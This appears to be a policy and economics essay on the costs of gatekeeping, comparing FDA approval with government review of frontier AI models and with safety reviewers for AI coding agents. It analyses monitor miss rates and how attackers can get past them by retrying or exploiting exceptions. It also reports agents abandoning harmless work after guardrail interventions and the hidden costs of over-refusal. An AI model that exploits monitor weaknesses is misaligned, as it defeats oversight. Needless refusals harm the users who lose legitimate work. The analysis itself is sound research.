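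The events of June make the worry about political abuse hard to dismiss. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. These facts don't prove that the shutdown was retaliation, but the public has no good way to rule that out when the process is secret. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the government approves one political party as a trusted partner before an election but not the other.

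Supporters of a formal law answer this objection by arguing that the government has already shown it will block models, so the choice is between a process with rules and one without. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also raises the concern that Washington now has a kill switch for American AI companies, whoever makes the complaint. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the shutdown (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Large developers can afford such tests more easily than small ones, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it supports.

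Rasser's proposal is the most detailed. A new agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers ran their own safety tests. In an emergency, it would check a specific claim within 72 hours and choose a proportionate response. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a fix and closer monitoring, while a severe threat could justify a temporary shutdown. The government would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days, and courts could review that decision. Restrictions would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

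Rules like these would probably have prevented an 18-day shutdown over a narrow jailbreak, but they wouldn't have prevented the jailbreak itself, since Fable 5 had already been through government review. The deadlines could also lead reviewers to rush approvals, as the FDA has done just before its own deadlines.

Rasser also wants to protect the agency's leaders from political pressure by giving them fixed terms, but that may no longer work. In late June, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of agencies that use executive power, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Published reasons and court review are more promising safeguards because they don't depend on the leaders' independence. Dean Ball instead proposes that private auditors check developers' safety practices under government supervision. That would reduce the president's control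 over individual releases, but auditors paid by developers could be reluctant to fail them.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons to doubt that drug approval would transfer easily to AI, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its harms. Before a drug trial, researchers can decide what to measure, such as deaths or heart attacks, and how large a difference would matter. In June, Anthropic and the government couldn't agree whether a single demonstration was trivial or dangerous. A mandatory review would have faced the same dispute, with no agreed test to settle it.

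They also note that one person can use a model to attack thousands of people who have never used it, and a trial of ordinary users could easily miss that danger.

Responsibility for AI is also more divided. One company may train a model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may connect it to tools that make it more dangerous. A regulator that approves the first company's model learns little about what the third will do with it. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, and they expect better testing methods to solve some of these problems. Their argument supports developing the tests and hiring the staff before giving a regulator broad power to refuse models.

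### Companies that delay their own models

Developers also hold back their own models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and waited until June to offer the public a similar model, Fable 5, with stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards for weaknesses and strengthening the safeguards before the June preview. OpenAI's November rules set separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

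A company loses sales by delaying a model, so its refusal to release one is fairly convincing evidence of a problem, while its approval is weaker evidence of safety. The FDA, by contrast, is biased toward refusal because it fears blame. A company that bears only part of the harm from a dangerous release will tend to set its standard too low, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar model. Outside reviewers could correct for this by concentrating on models the company has approved and leaving the company to decide which models to delay further.

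## Who ends up bearing the cost?

When a gatekeeper delays a product, the applicant usually pays first, because it has to keep paying wages before it can sell the product. It may later recover some of that money from customers. But much of the loss falls on the people who would have used the product, so it never appears in the applicant's accounts.

*Cost of Caution* (Sun and Philipson, 2010) estimates that getting HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV, one year earlier would have been worth $19 billion to patients in longer lives and $4 billion to the company in extra profit. On those figures, patients bear about 83% of the loss from a year's delay. The split may differ for ordinary drugs, because Sun and Philipson deliberately chose great successes. They wrote for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, and recommend faster approval.

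### When customers pay

An applicant can pass an expense on to its customers if its competitors face the same expense. Suppose several companies each sell a similar app to 100,000 customers for $50 a year and barely make a profit. A new review costs each company $200,000 a year, or $2 per customer. Some companies will leave the market until the rest can charge about $52, so customers end up paying for the review.

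If only one company's app is stuck in a queue, that company can't charge $52, because its customers would buy a rival's app. It also can't bill anyone for the months when it had nothing to sell, so its owners and employees bear the loss.

A company with no close competitors, such as the maker of a patented drug, probably already charges the most profitable price. A one-off review expense doesn't change that price, so the company pays it at first. Customers are worse off later if the company responds by developing fewer drugs. An expense that grows with every sale, such as an identity check for each new user, raises the price even without competition.

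Medical devices provide some evidence of what customers pay. Under FDA rules, Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval, Class II devices usually need only to be similar to one already on sale, and Class I devices generally need only to be registered. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it didn't move. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32%, which Rogers attributes to greater competition. The price data cover only 15 types of device, and they record the price of the whole procedure, not of the device alone.

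### Why small applicants suffer more

A $200,000 review takes 20% of the revenue from a $1 million product and 0.02% of the revenue from a $1 billion one. If both products would otherwise make a 15% profit, the small one now loses money, while the large one's profit hardly changes. Waiting is also harder for a small company. A start-up with a year of cash uses a quarter of it during a three-month delay, while a large company has income from its other products.

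The amounts can be much larger than $200,000. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, which put average FDA-related spending at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

When the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II, the number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Patents and FDA submissions more than doubled, and small firms with little regulatory experience accounted for the largest increases in innovation.

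The effect of removing the lighter Class II review was less clear. The number of new entrants rose by 72%, but existing companies expanded into these devices no faster than before. Patents rose by 62%, though this was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. All of these devices were established products that the FDA considered relatively safe, so the results are weak evidence about new and dangerous ones.

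Small companies may also wait longer for the same decision. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs it had not approved. The paper attributes 30–55% of large firms' speed advantage to familiarity, because the FDA knows more about a company that has applied many times and needs less time to decide whether to trust its next application. A well-known company can benefit from this even if its safety record is slightly below average. The paper found no consistent evidence that political influence explained the advantage, so stricter lobbying rules would probably not remove it.

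A 1999 study by Mary Olson found that large firms no longer got faster decisions in later years. Reviewers' incentives can apparently reduce that advantage, so slower decisions for small companies aren't inevitable.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, from *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), a firm's size can also affect which mistakes a regulator makes. Testing is more of a burden for small firms, so they are tempted to apply after little testing even if their products are weak. A regulator that expects this will reject some good products from small firms and trust large firms too much. After long testing the pattern reverses, because a small firm that has kept paying for tests probably has a good product. FDA data on wrongful approvals fit the model, but Carpenter and Ting didn't test its predictions about wrongful denials.

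Being first can also be a disadvantage. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the researcher Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in review than the second, or just over seven months. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of a product's lifetime revenue. The pioneer in effect bears the cost of teaching the regulator what to ask, and its competitors benefit. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

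With drugs, however, Zucker (2010) reports in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* that the FDA treats the first drugs for a disease more favourably than later ones, even when the later ones are better. One explanation is that patients put less pressure on the agency once they have some treatment.

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than start-ups could. A high threshold for review could exempt start-ups that train small models, but start-ups that build products on large models would still have to wait for those models to be approved.

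### People who never learn what they missed

Soft contact lenses were among the devices that moved from Class III to Class II, a change that took effect in 1994 after nearly a decade of delay. Rogers says the change helped bring about a breakthrough that led to the popular Acuvue brand. People who wore worse lenses in the meantime had no reason to blame the FDA, because nobody could have shown them the better ones.

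Some of these losses are features missing from products that do reach the market. *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, an interview study, quotes a consultant who says companies quickly change a product's purpose or design to stay outside the rules, and users get "a less feature rich product". A developer of AI agents could do the same by leaving out a useful tool that would trigger a review.

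An exception doesn't help people who can't realistically use it. In a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), senators asked about oxprenolol, a heart drug that the FDA had kept off the market because a similar drug had been linked to cancer in animals. Doctors could still get it for the occasional patient who did not respond to the approved alternative. Murray Weiner, a drug company executive, called this arrangement close to useless for public health and doubted that any American pharmacy stocked the drug. Weiner had a commercial interest in saying this, but it is hard for patients to ask for a drug that neither they nor their pharmacists have seen.

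### What reviewers are blamed for

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, is often quoted as saying that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug. The FDA's short official biography, *Alexander Schmidt*, describes an agency "buffeted by frequent congressional hearings" in those years.

The 1974 Senate hearing shows that the contrast was real but not absolute. Senator Edward Kennedy began by describing complaints that the FDA was too slow and complaints that it was too lax. Ten FDA employees and one former employee then testified under subpoena, and Kennedy said their evidence showed pressure from drug companies. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt replied that the two sides were complaining about the same drugs. A medical journal had just criticised the FDA for keeping propranolol and similar drugs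 from patients with high blood pressure, while witnesses at the hearing objected to the agency's approval of propranolol for chest pain.

The hearing also shows why complaints about delay carry less weight. The people who would have benefited weren't there, so drug companies made the argument, and Kennedy pointed out that the companies also wanted to make a profit.

According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, FDA reviewers face no lawsuits for negligence, but a bad approval can ruin a career. Miller, who described how his supervisor refused to approve insulin too quickly, gives the example of the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but temporarily paralysed a small number of people. He says mistakes like this bring congressional hearings and hostile editorials.

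The break-even formula can show how much such incentives matter. In the running example, a gatekeeper that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones should refuse everything if more than 0.2% are harmful. A reviewer who feels all of the damage but only a tenth of the lost benefit will refuse everything once more than 0.02% are harmful. A company that feels all of the lost benefit but only a tenth of the damage will allow everything until about 2% are harmful, and both it and the reviewer may believe they are being reasonable.

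The bias towards refusal weakens when patients with a specific disease are waiting for a specific treatment, because they can make a delay as visible as a bad approval. AIDS activists put heavy pressure on the FDA in the 1980s. In July 2026, a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) criticised the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease.

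Some reviewers have also felt pressure to approve. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long argued for stricter drug regulation, surveyed FDA medical officers a few years after companies began paying fees for reviews. Nine officers named 19 drugs they thought the agency had wrongly moved to its accelerated track. Nine also reported a total of 23 inappropriate phone calls about drugs they were reviewing. The numbers are small and come from officers who chose to answer, but they show that fear of blame isn't the only influence on reviewers.

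### Is caution worth something to applicants?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind several of these studies, takes a more favourable view of caution. He and his colleagues call drug approval "reputationally irreversible". The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, but this doesn't repair the agency's reputation and may damage it further, because the agency is admitting its mistake. Waiting for more information is therefore valuable to the agency.

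Review can also benefit companies. Rogers cites a 2010 argument by Carpenter and others that review builds demand and encourages companies to enter a market. Suppose a drug that works is worth $1,000 to a patient and one that doesn't work does $1,000 of harm. If half of the drugs on sale work and nobody can tell which, the average drug is worth nothing and sensible patients buy none. If approval guarantees that 95% work, the average drug is worth $900. If a scandal over one company's drug then convinces patients that only 70% work, they value the average drug at $400, and other companies lose sales even if their drugs work.

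This argument strongly supports accurate review, but it gives much weaker support for delaying a decision when the evidence is already convincing. Publishing the evidence on the insulin that Miller reviewed would have protected public trust better than delaying the decision. The delay was also short, because the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after receiving the application.

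The argument applies to AI only where customers rely on the gatekeeper's judgment. A business that knows nothing about software may buy a plugin because a trusted store approved it, but having to approve her own agent's commands doesn't give a programmer that kind of confidence.

### Rules that use up other people's time

The time spent following a security rule usually comes from people outside the team that wrote it. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that this makes it rational for users to ignore much security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

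Herley estimates that one hour a year from each of 180 million American internet users was worth $2.6 billion, at twice the minimum wage. If users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, their time would be worth about 100 times all the losses from that kind of fraud. Banks usually refunded stolen money, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported an unauthorised transfer within two days. Customers who checked addresses were therefore doing work that mostly benefited the bank.

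One weakness in this argument is that current losses may be low partly because some people follow the advice. If everyone stopped, attackers might try harder and losses could rise. Herley's calculation is more useful for judging an additional rule than for judging what would happen without any rules.

The same problem can arise with approval prompts for AI agents. If 1,000 developers each answer 50 prompts a day at ten seconds each, they spend a total of about 139 hours a day on them. At $100 an hour and 250 working days a year, that costs about $3.5 million a year, and none of it appears in the security team's budget. Charging the team for this time would encourage it to remove pointless prompts. But the company should also charge the team for damage done by commands that get through, or the team will have a reason to remove useful prompts as well.

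### When approval protects the applicant

When an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients may not be able to recover their losses. The attacker is often impossible to find, and the developer may not be legally responsible.

Regulatory approval can make it harder for injured people to get compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law, so if the FDA wrongly approves such a device, injured patients bear more of the loss. A law that required approval for AI models could have the same effect unless it expressly allowed victims to sue.

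### Ways to move the cost

Fees shift the cost of reviewers from taxpayers to applicants. A flat fee is hardest on small companies, but a gatekeeper can charge a share of revenue instead. If it reviews 90 products with revenue of $1 million each and 10 with revenue of $1 billion each, at $200,000 per review, a fee of about 0.2% of revenue would cover all the reviews. The fee would be about $2,000 for each small product and $2 million for each large one. Fees can reduce wrongful approvals if the money pays for more careful work, but they also make the gatekeeper depend on money from the companies it reviews. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a higher price for applying can increase wrongful approvals, because the regulator takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality.

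A deadline shifts the burden of delay from applicants to the gatekeeper, which has to hire staff or work faster. If the gatekeeper misses the deadline, automatic approval transfers the risk to users and outsiders, while a refund of the fee makes the gatekeeper pay. Even without automatic approval, deadlines can lead to rushed decisions, as they did at the FDA. A gatekeeper could also avoid refunds by refusing applications at the last minute, so outsiders checking for rushed decisions would need to look for a rise in refusals as well as approvals just before the deadline.

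Writing down the reasons for a denial takes reviewers' time but saves applicants from guessing what went wrong. If the gatekeeper publishes those reasons, later applicants also benefit, and the first applicant no longer has to work out the rules alone. In 1974 Schmidt promised senators that the FDA would explain its decisions openly. At the same hearing, Kennedy read out a 1972 memo describing a policy of destroying verbatim transcripts of advisory meetings once the committee had approved a summary. Publishing the reasons for approvals would help outsiders find wrongful ones, though too much detail could help attackers.

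Appeals also add work for the gatekeeper, and they most help applicants who can afford lawyers and experts. The drug industry asked for a scientific appeal process at the 1974 hearing. If only applicants can appeal, every successful appeal leads to an approval, and outsiders bear the added risk. Letting outsiders challenge approvals would be fairer, but competitors could use these challenges to delay one another.

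Lyons prefers liability to government approval of AI models, because courts respond to actual harm instead of guesses about the future. Rogers's findings give this some support. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, companies lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance, and serious injuries and deaths fell. The improvement came mostly from large companies. A small company can go bankrupt instead of paying, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA removed Class II review from other devices after the legal defence was already gone.

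Those were mature, fairly low-risk products. If an AI model enabled an attack that did $10 billion of damage, a developer with $50 million could pay at most 0.5% of it. Requiring insurance would help, because an insurer would have reason to check the model and charge more for a dangerous one. But insurers could then also block a new company by refusing to cover it.

Compensation for wrongful denials makes the gatekeeper pay for being too cautious. A government that cuts off an AI model, as the US did in June 2026, could be required to pay the developer and its customers if an independent panel later found the decision unjustified. This would protect customers who had built a business on the model, but it might make officials too reluctant to act in a real emergency unless they faced a similar charge for wrongful approvals.

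People who don't know what they missed can't be compensated. Sun and Philipson suggest an ombudsman to examine how the FDA's rules affect development times. An ombudsman could speak for these people without making any approval easier. Sun and Philipson also suggest performance incentives for the agency's regulators, but rewards for speed would increase wrongful approvals unless reviewers also lost money when a product they approved turned out to be dangerous.

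When a review covers a single action by an agent, the same person is often the applicant, the customer and the reviewer, so whoever suffers from a bad rule can usually change it. In reviews of tools and whole models, separate groups fill these roles.

| Who bears the cost | An agent's action | A tool or app | A whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The user loses a few minutes, or the whole task if there is no other way to do it | The developer loses sales and may run out of cash | The company loses revenue but can often keep selling an older model |
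| Customers | People waiting for the user's work get it late | Existing users wait for repairs and new features | Businesses that depend on the model may have to rebuild their products |
| People who never know | Usually few | People who would have used a tool that nobody built | Possibly millions, through products and research that nobody started |
| Reviewer | The user spends attention, or pays for a classifier | The store pays its staff and takes the blame for scams | Officials take the blame for an attack but rarely for a delay |
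| Outsiders, after a wrongful approval | People whose data the agent leaks or deletes | People whom criminals reach through the users' accounts | Anyone whom an attacker targets with the model |

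## What error rates would justify default denial for AI agents?

Anthropic has published error rates for a strict and a more lenient version of the same reviewer, auto mode, so we can calculate when the strict one is worth using. The strict version uses only a quick check, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The lenient version adds another check, and it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones.

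### The quick check alone or both checks

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 50 of them (0.5%) are dangerous. The quick check alone refuses about 806 more harmless actions than both checks together, and stops about five more dangerous ones. It is the better choice only if a dangerous action is more than 155 times as harmful as a wrongful denial. If only 0.05% of actions are dangerous, a dangerous action has to be more than about 1,560 times as harmful.

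The same error rates show when a company would do better with no reviewer or by refusing every action. The table gives the cheapest policy for each ratio of the damage from a dangerous action to the loss from a wrongful denial. It leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Cheapest policy | If 0.5% of actions are dangerous | If 0.05% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | Ratio below 1 | Below 10 |
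| Both checks | 1 to 155 | 10 to 1,560 |
| Quick check alone | 155 to 2,760 | 1,560 to 27,700 |
| Deny everything | Above 2,760 | Above 27,700 |

In the running example, a dangerous request does $50,000 of damage and a harmless one is worth $100, a ratio of 500. At that ratio, the quick check alone is better if 0.5% of requests are dangerous, and both checks together are better if 0.05% are. A tenfold error in this base rate therefore changes which option is better, and nobody has published a reliable base rate for coding agents.

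The share of an agent's actions that are dangerous could be very low. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Software had already flagged those events as suspicious, so attacks were probably an even smaller share of all network activity. If 0.01% of an agent's actions were dangerous, the quick check alone would be worthwhile only above a ratio of about 7,800.

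The figure of 155 is also rough because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. The slower check let through about five that the quick check would have stopped. If the 52 were a random sample, the true difference in miss rates could range from about 5 to 21 percentage points, and the break-even ratio from about 75 to 340.

The cost of a wrongful denial matters just as much. At the 0.5% base rate, if a wrongful denial leads to a retry that costs 10 cents, the quick check alone is worthwhile when a dangerous action does more than $15.50 of damage. If wrongful denials cost $10 on average because some of them end the task, that threshold rises to $1,550.

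Agents sometimes give up too early. *AgentGuard* (2026) examined 300 runs of a coding agent with guardrails that could stop abnormal actions. In 55 runs, an intervention led the agent to leave undone some harmless work it could have finished. Some of those interventions were correct, so even a correct refusal can result in lost work, which the break-even formulas leave out.

### Errors over a long task

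With both checks, the chance of at least one wrongful denial rises from 33% in a task of 100 harmless actions to 55% in a task of 200. With the quick check alone, a 200-action task would have about 17 wrongful denials, and around a quarter of these tasks would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks, after which a person has to step in. That strict setting would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

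Misses also add up over a task. If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a 200-action task contains one on average. With both checks in use, at least one dangerous action would get through in about 16% of tasks, compared with about 6% with the quick check alone. A company deciding what it can safely hand to an agent would learn more from error rates per task than from error rates per action.

### Moving a risk threshold

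*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at six levels of strictness. The system gave each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's behaviour, the sensitivity of the data, signs of manipulation in the prompt and the trustworthiness of whoever had delegated the request. It refused any request that scored above a threshold or broke a fixed access rule, so a lower threshold was stricter.

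The researchers generated 1,093 attacks and 555 legitimate requests. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show how many more legitimate requests each step refuses for every additional attack it stops.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Extra refusals per extra attack stopped, in the test | The same, if 0.5% of requests are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
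| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% | | |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% | 0.6 | 235 |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% | 0.84 | 328 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% | 1.1 | 437 |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% | 2.0 | 772 |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 7.3 | 2,870 |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that an operator should go below 75 if one successful attack matters more than about 0.84 refused legitimate requests. That figure holds only for a workload with two attacks for every legitimate request, a mix the researchers didn't fit to any real workload. If attacks make up 0.5% of requests, the same change refuses about 328 legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops.

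The percentages are safer to apply to other settings than the ratio, because they don't depend on how many attacks the researchers generated. They still reflect the kinds of attacks and legitimate requests tested, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may reflect the structure of attacks they designed themselves.

Other tests have found that a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the kind of request. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), thresholds chosen to give few false alarms on one set of requests did not keep that low rate on new kinds of request. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that detectors with few wrongful blocks on one benchmark wrongly blocked a much larger share of harmless requests about the same topics as harmful ones. Even after recalibration, the paper's main detectors blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests. A company should therefore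 set a threshold using its own traffic and check it again when the work changes.

In Ali and colleagues' tests, simple rules stopped most of the attacks without refusing any legitimate requests. Ordinary role permissions alone stopped 67.4%, and adding a rule that kept each organisation's users out of other organisations' data raised this to 72.3%. The risk threshold of 75 and a minimum trust level for delegated requests together added only 2.3 percentage points and caused all 26 wrongful denials. The simple rules had an advantage because the researchers built some of the attacks to violate exactly those rules. Still, it makes sense to write the exact rules before tightening a threshold.

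### Actions that can be undone

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that reversibility should mainly determine how confident a system must be before it lets an agent act. The break-even formula supports this. Suppose a bad edit takes $2 of someone's time to undo and a harmless edit is worth $1. Without a reviewer, a company should let the agent edit freely unless more than a third of its edits are bad. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder for this reason.

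But someone has to notice a mistake before it can be undone. If one bad edit in 100 goes unnoticed until it has done $5,000 of damage, the average bad edit costs about $52, and the break-even base rate of bad edits falls from a third to just under 2%. Allowing edits is still right if 0.5% are bad, though the margin is much smaller. Automated tests that catch bad edits would help more here than refusals.

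Making mistakes easy to undo may also encourage carelessness. Bhatia and Neuman worry that developers will let agents guess more often if the system quietly repairs the mistakes. They compare this to drivers taking more risks because they have seatbelts. Researchers still dispute that effect, and nobody has measured it in systems of several agents. Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every reversal against the agent that caused it, even if the mistake did no lasting harm. This record would also help a company estimate its base rate.

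### Permanent actions with limited damage

Nobody can take back an email or a payment, but a company can usually cap the damage. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists one product's recommended defaults as of October 2026. They block permanent deletion, destructive database commands and the reading of passwords or keys. The agent must ask before deploying software to customers or sending data to an outside server, but it may push code to a specified repository.

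Sorting actions by type this way is sensible because the ratio of damage to benefit varies so much between them. Suppose an agent's mistaken deletion of a database costs $20,000 and a wrongful denial costs $10. The ratio is 2,000, so at a base rate of 0.5% the quick check alone is the cheapest policy. If the company keeps a tested backup and could recover for $500, the ratio falls to 50 and it can use both checks instead, which would avoid about 806 wrongful denials per 10,000 actions. A spending limit can lower the ratio for payments in the same way.

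Default-deny can also work well when it applies only to an action's recipient. Ali and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a public test of agents under attack. Their system allowed money, messages and invitations to go only to people named by the user or listed in the organisation's directory. High-risk actions such as deletion also needed a matching word in the user's request. These rules blocked 523 of 588 attacks and affected 6 of 97 legitimate tasks, five of which involved inviting someone whose address the agent had found on a web page. The rules missed attacks that used an approved recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. The researchers replayed recorded actions, so the results don't show how a live agent would have responded to a refusal.

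When an action can't be undone, the timing of a refusal matters too. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat for its user. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the transaction, and the user loses the deposit. If the deposit was $300 and she valued the lost privacy at $200, the refusal left her $100 worse off than sharing the data would have, and without the flat.

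One proposal is for the system to show the user this choice before it stops the transaction. That works only if she is awake and has time to answer. It would be better still to ask the agency, before paying the deposit, what documents it needs, because a refusal at that point would cost her almost nothing.

### Catastrophic harm with unknown odds

For a capability that might cause a catastrophe, the break-even formula can justify either approval or refusal, depending on whose estimate of the risk is used. Suppose that refusing a model for a year loses $1 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Refusal is right if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%. If informed estimates run from 0.0001% to 1%, they fall on both sides of that threshold. A more accurate reviewer wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody has a sample of catastrophes on which to measure the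 reviewer's miss rate.

However, the gatekeeper can often postpone the decision and learn more in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of doing so quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Henry (1974). In the standard example, an owner can develop a piece of wild land now or later, but can never restore it once it is developed.

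*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies this to land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. In its partly hypothetical figures, development has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion and preservation only $0.76 billion. But research might show that the plant is extremely valuable, so keeping the choice open is worth another $328 million. Developing the land now is right only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

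Suppose an AI capability brings $10 million a year in benefits, with a 20% chance that it also does $40 million a year in damage. Releasing it is worth $2 million a year on average, which seems to favour release. The table shows what happens over two years if the gatekeeper finds out after the first year whether the capability is dangerous. It covers the case where the gatekeeper can find out from research and the case where it can find out only from the capability's use.

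| How the gatekeeper learns | Release is reversible | Release is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Research gives the answer after a year, with or without release | Release now: $10 million. Wait: $8 million | Release now: $4 million. Wait: $8 million |
| Only use gives the answer | Release now: $10 million. Wait: $2 million | Release now: $4 million. Wait: $2 million |

Waiting for research is worth an average of $8 million because it gives an 80% chance of safely earning $10 million in the second year. A permanent release earns an average of $2 million a year, whatever the research finds. If the release is reversible, the gatekeeper can earn an average of $2 million in the first year and still act on the research findings in the second. If the danger can be discovered only through use, a gatekeeper that waits learns nothing about it by waiting.

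With these figures, waiting is best only when a release cannot be reversed and research can answer the question without one. Two economic models of AI differ mainly on the second condition. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks over time and concludes that adoption should be gradual. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that harms can be discovered only through use, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

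Fisher and Hanemann had already made this distinction for land in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but a biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. They thought the biologist's situation was more typical of conservation.

AI has both kinds of uncertainty. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can break into a computer system, but not how millions of people will use the model. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, so refusal is easiest to defend while somebody is running a test that could change the decision. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if attackers exploit flaws that the refused model would have helped defenders fix.

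Learning from use helps only if the harm starts small enough for people to notice it and stop. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, people learn too late to prevent it, which is a strong reason to refuse such a capability even when refusal slows learning.

A limited trial can sometimes provide the information without the full risk of release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow a product's release or require a trial with a small group and use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They give Project Glasswing as an example of such a trial.

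The value of a trial depends on how much a small group can reveal. In the example above, suppose 1% of users get the capability permanently. The trial is worth almost $8 million if their use is certain to reveal any danger, but only about $2.1 million if it has a 1% chance of doing so, which is hardly more than the value of waiting without learning anything. Glasswing's partners could show how useful Mythos Preview was to defenders, but they couldn't show what criminals would do with it. If a single user could cause the catastrophe, even a small trial may be too dangerous.

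### Attackers who adapt

The calculations so far leave out that attackers can try again after being blocked. An attack with a 6.6% chance of passing the quick check has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Against both checks, the chance is about 85%. Auto mode's rule that three blocks in a row bring in a person would cut these chances to about 19% and 43%, respectively. A limit on repeated attempts can therefore reduce an attacker's chance of success more than the choice between the two settings does.

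Attackers can also study what the gatekeeper allows. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined standing exceptions in rules that detect attacks. Of the exceptions based on a file's name or location, an attacker could satisfy 64% with no difficulty. Another 33% applied to protected locations, which an attacker would need special privileges to use. Before granting a lasting exception, a gatekeeper should assess how hard it would be for an attacker to qualify.

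A clear advantage of default-deny is that nobody has to predict new attacks. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, compared a classifier that had a list of permitted purposes with one that had a list of forbidden ones. It tested them on messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for work such as banking and travel. The classifier with the forbidden list let through 49% of the messages it should have stopped. The classifier with a refined list of permitted purposes let through 4.7% and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages.

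That comparison exaggerates the gain in safety, because many of the messages were merely off-topic, such as a travel request to a banking assistant. The gap was much narrower for deliberate attacks, of which the forbidden list caught 87% and the permitted list at least 97%. Using both lists more than doubled wrongful blocks, to 8.2%, and made the classifier slightly less accurate overall.

A strict default can also drive attackers elsewhere, which lowers the base rate of attacks. The gatekeeper may then see very few attacks, decide that its rules are too strict and relax them, which brings the attackers back.

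### Why wrongful denials go uncounted

Wrongful denials are hard to count because a refused request has no outcome to observe. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) gives examples from other fields. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and an employer never sees the work of someone it didn't hire.

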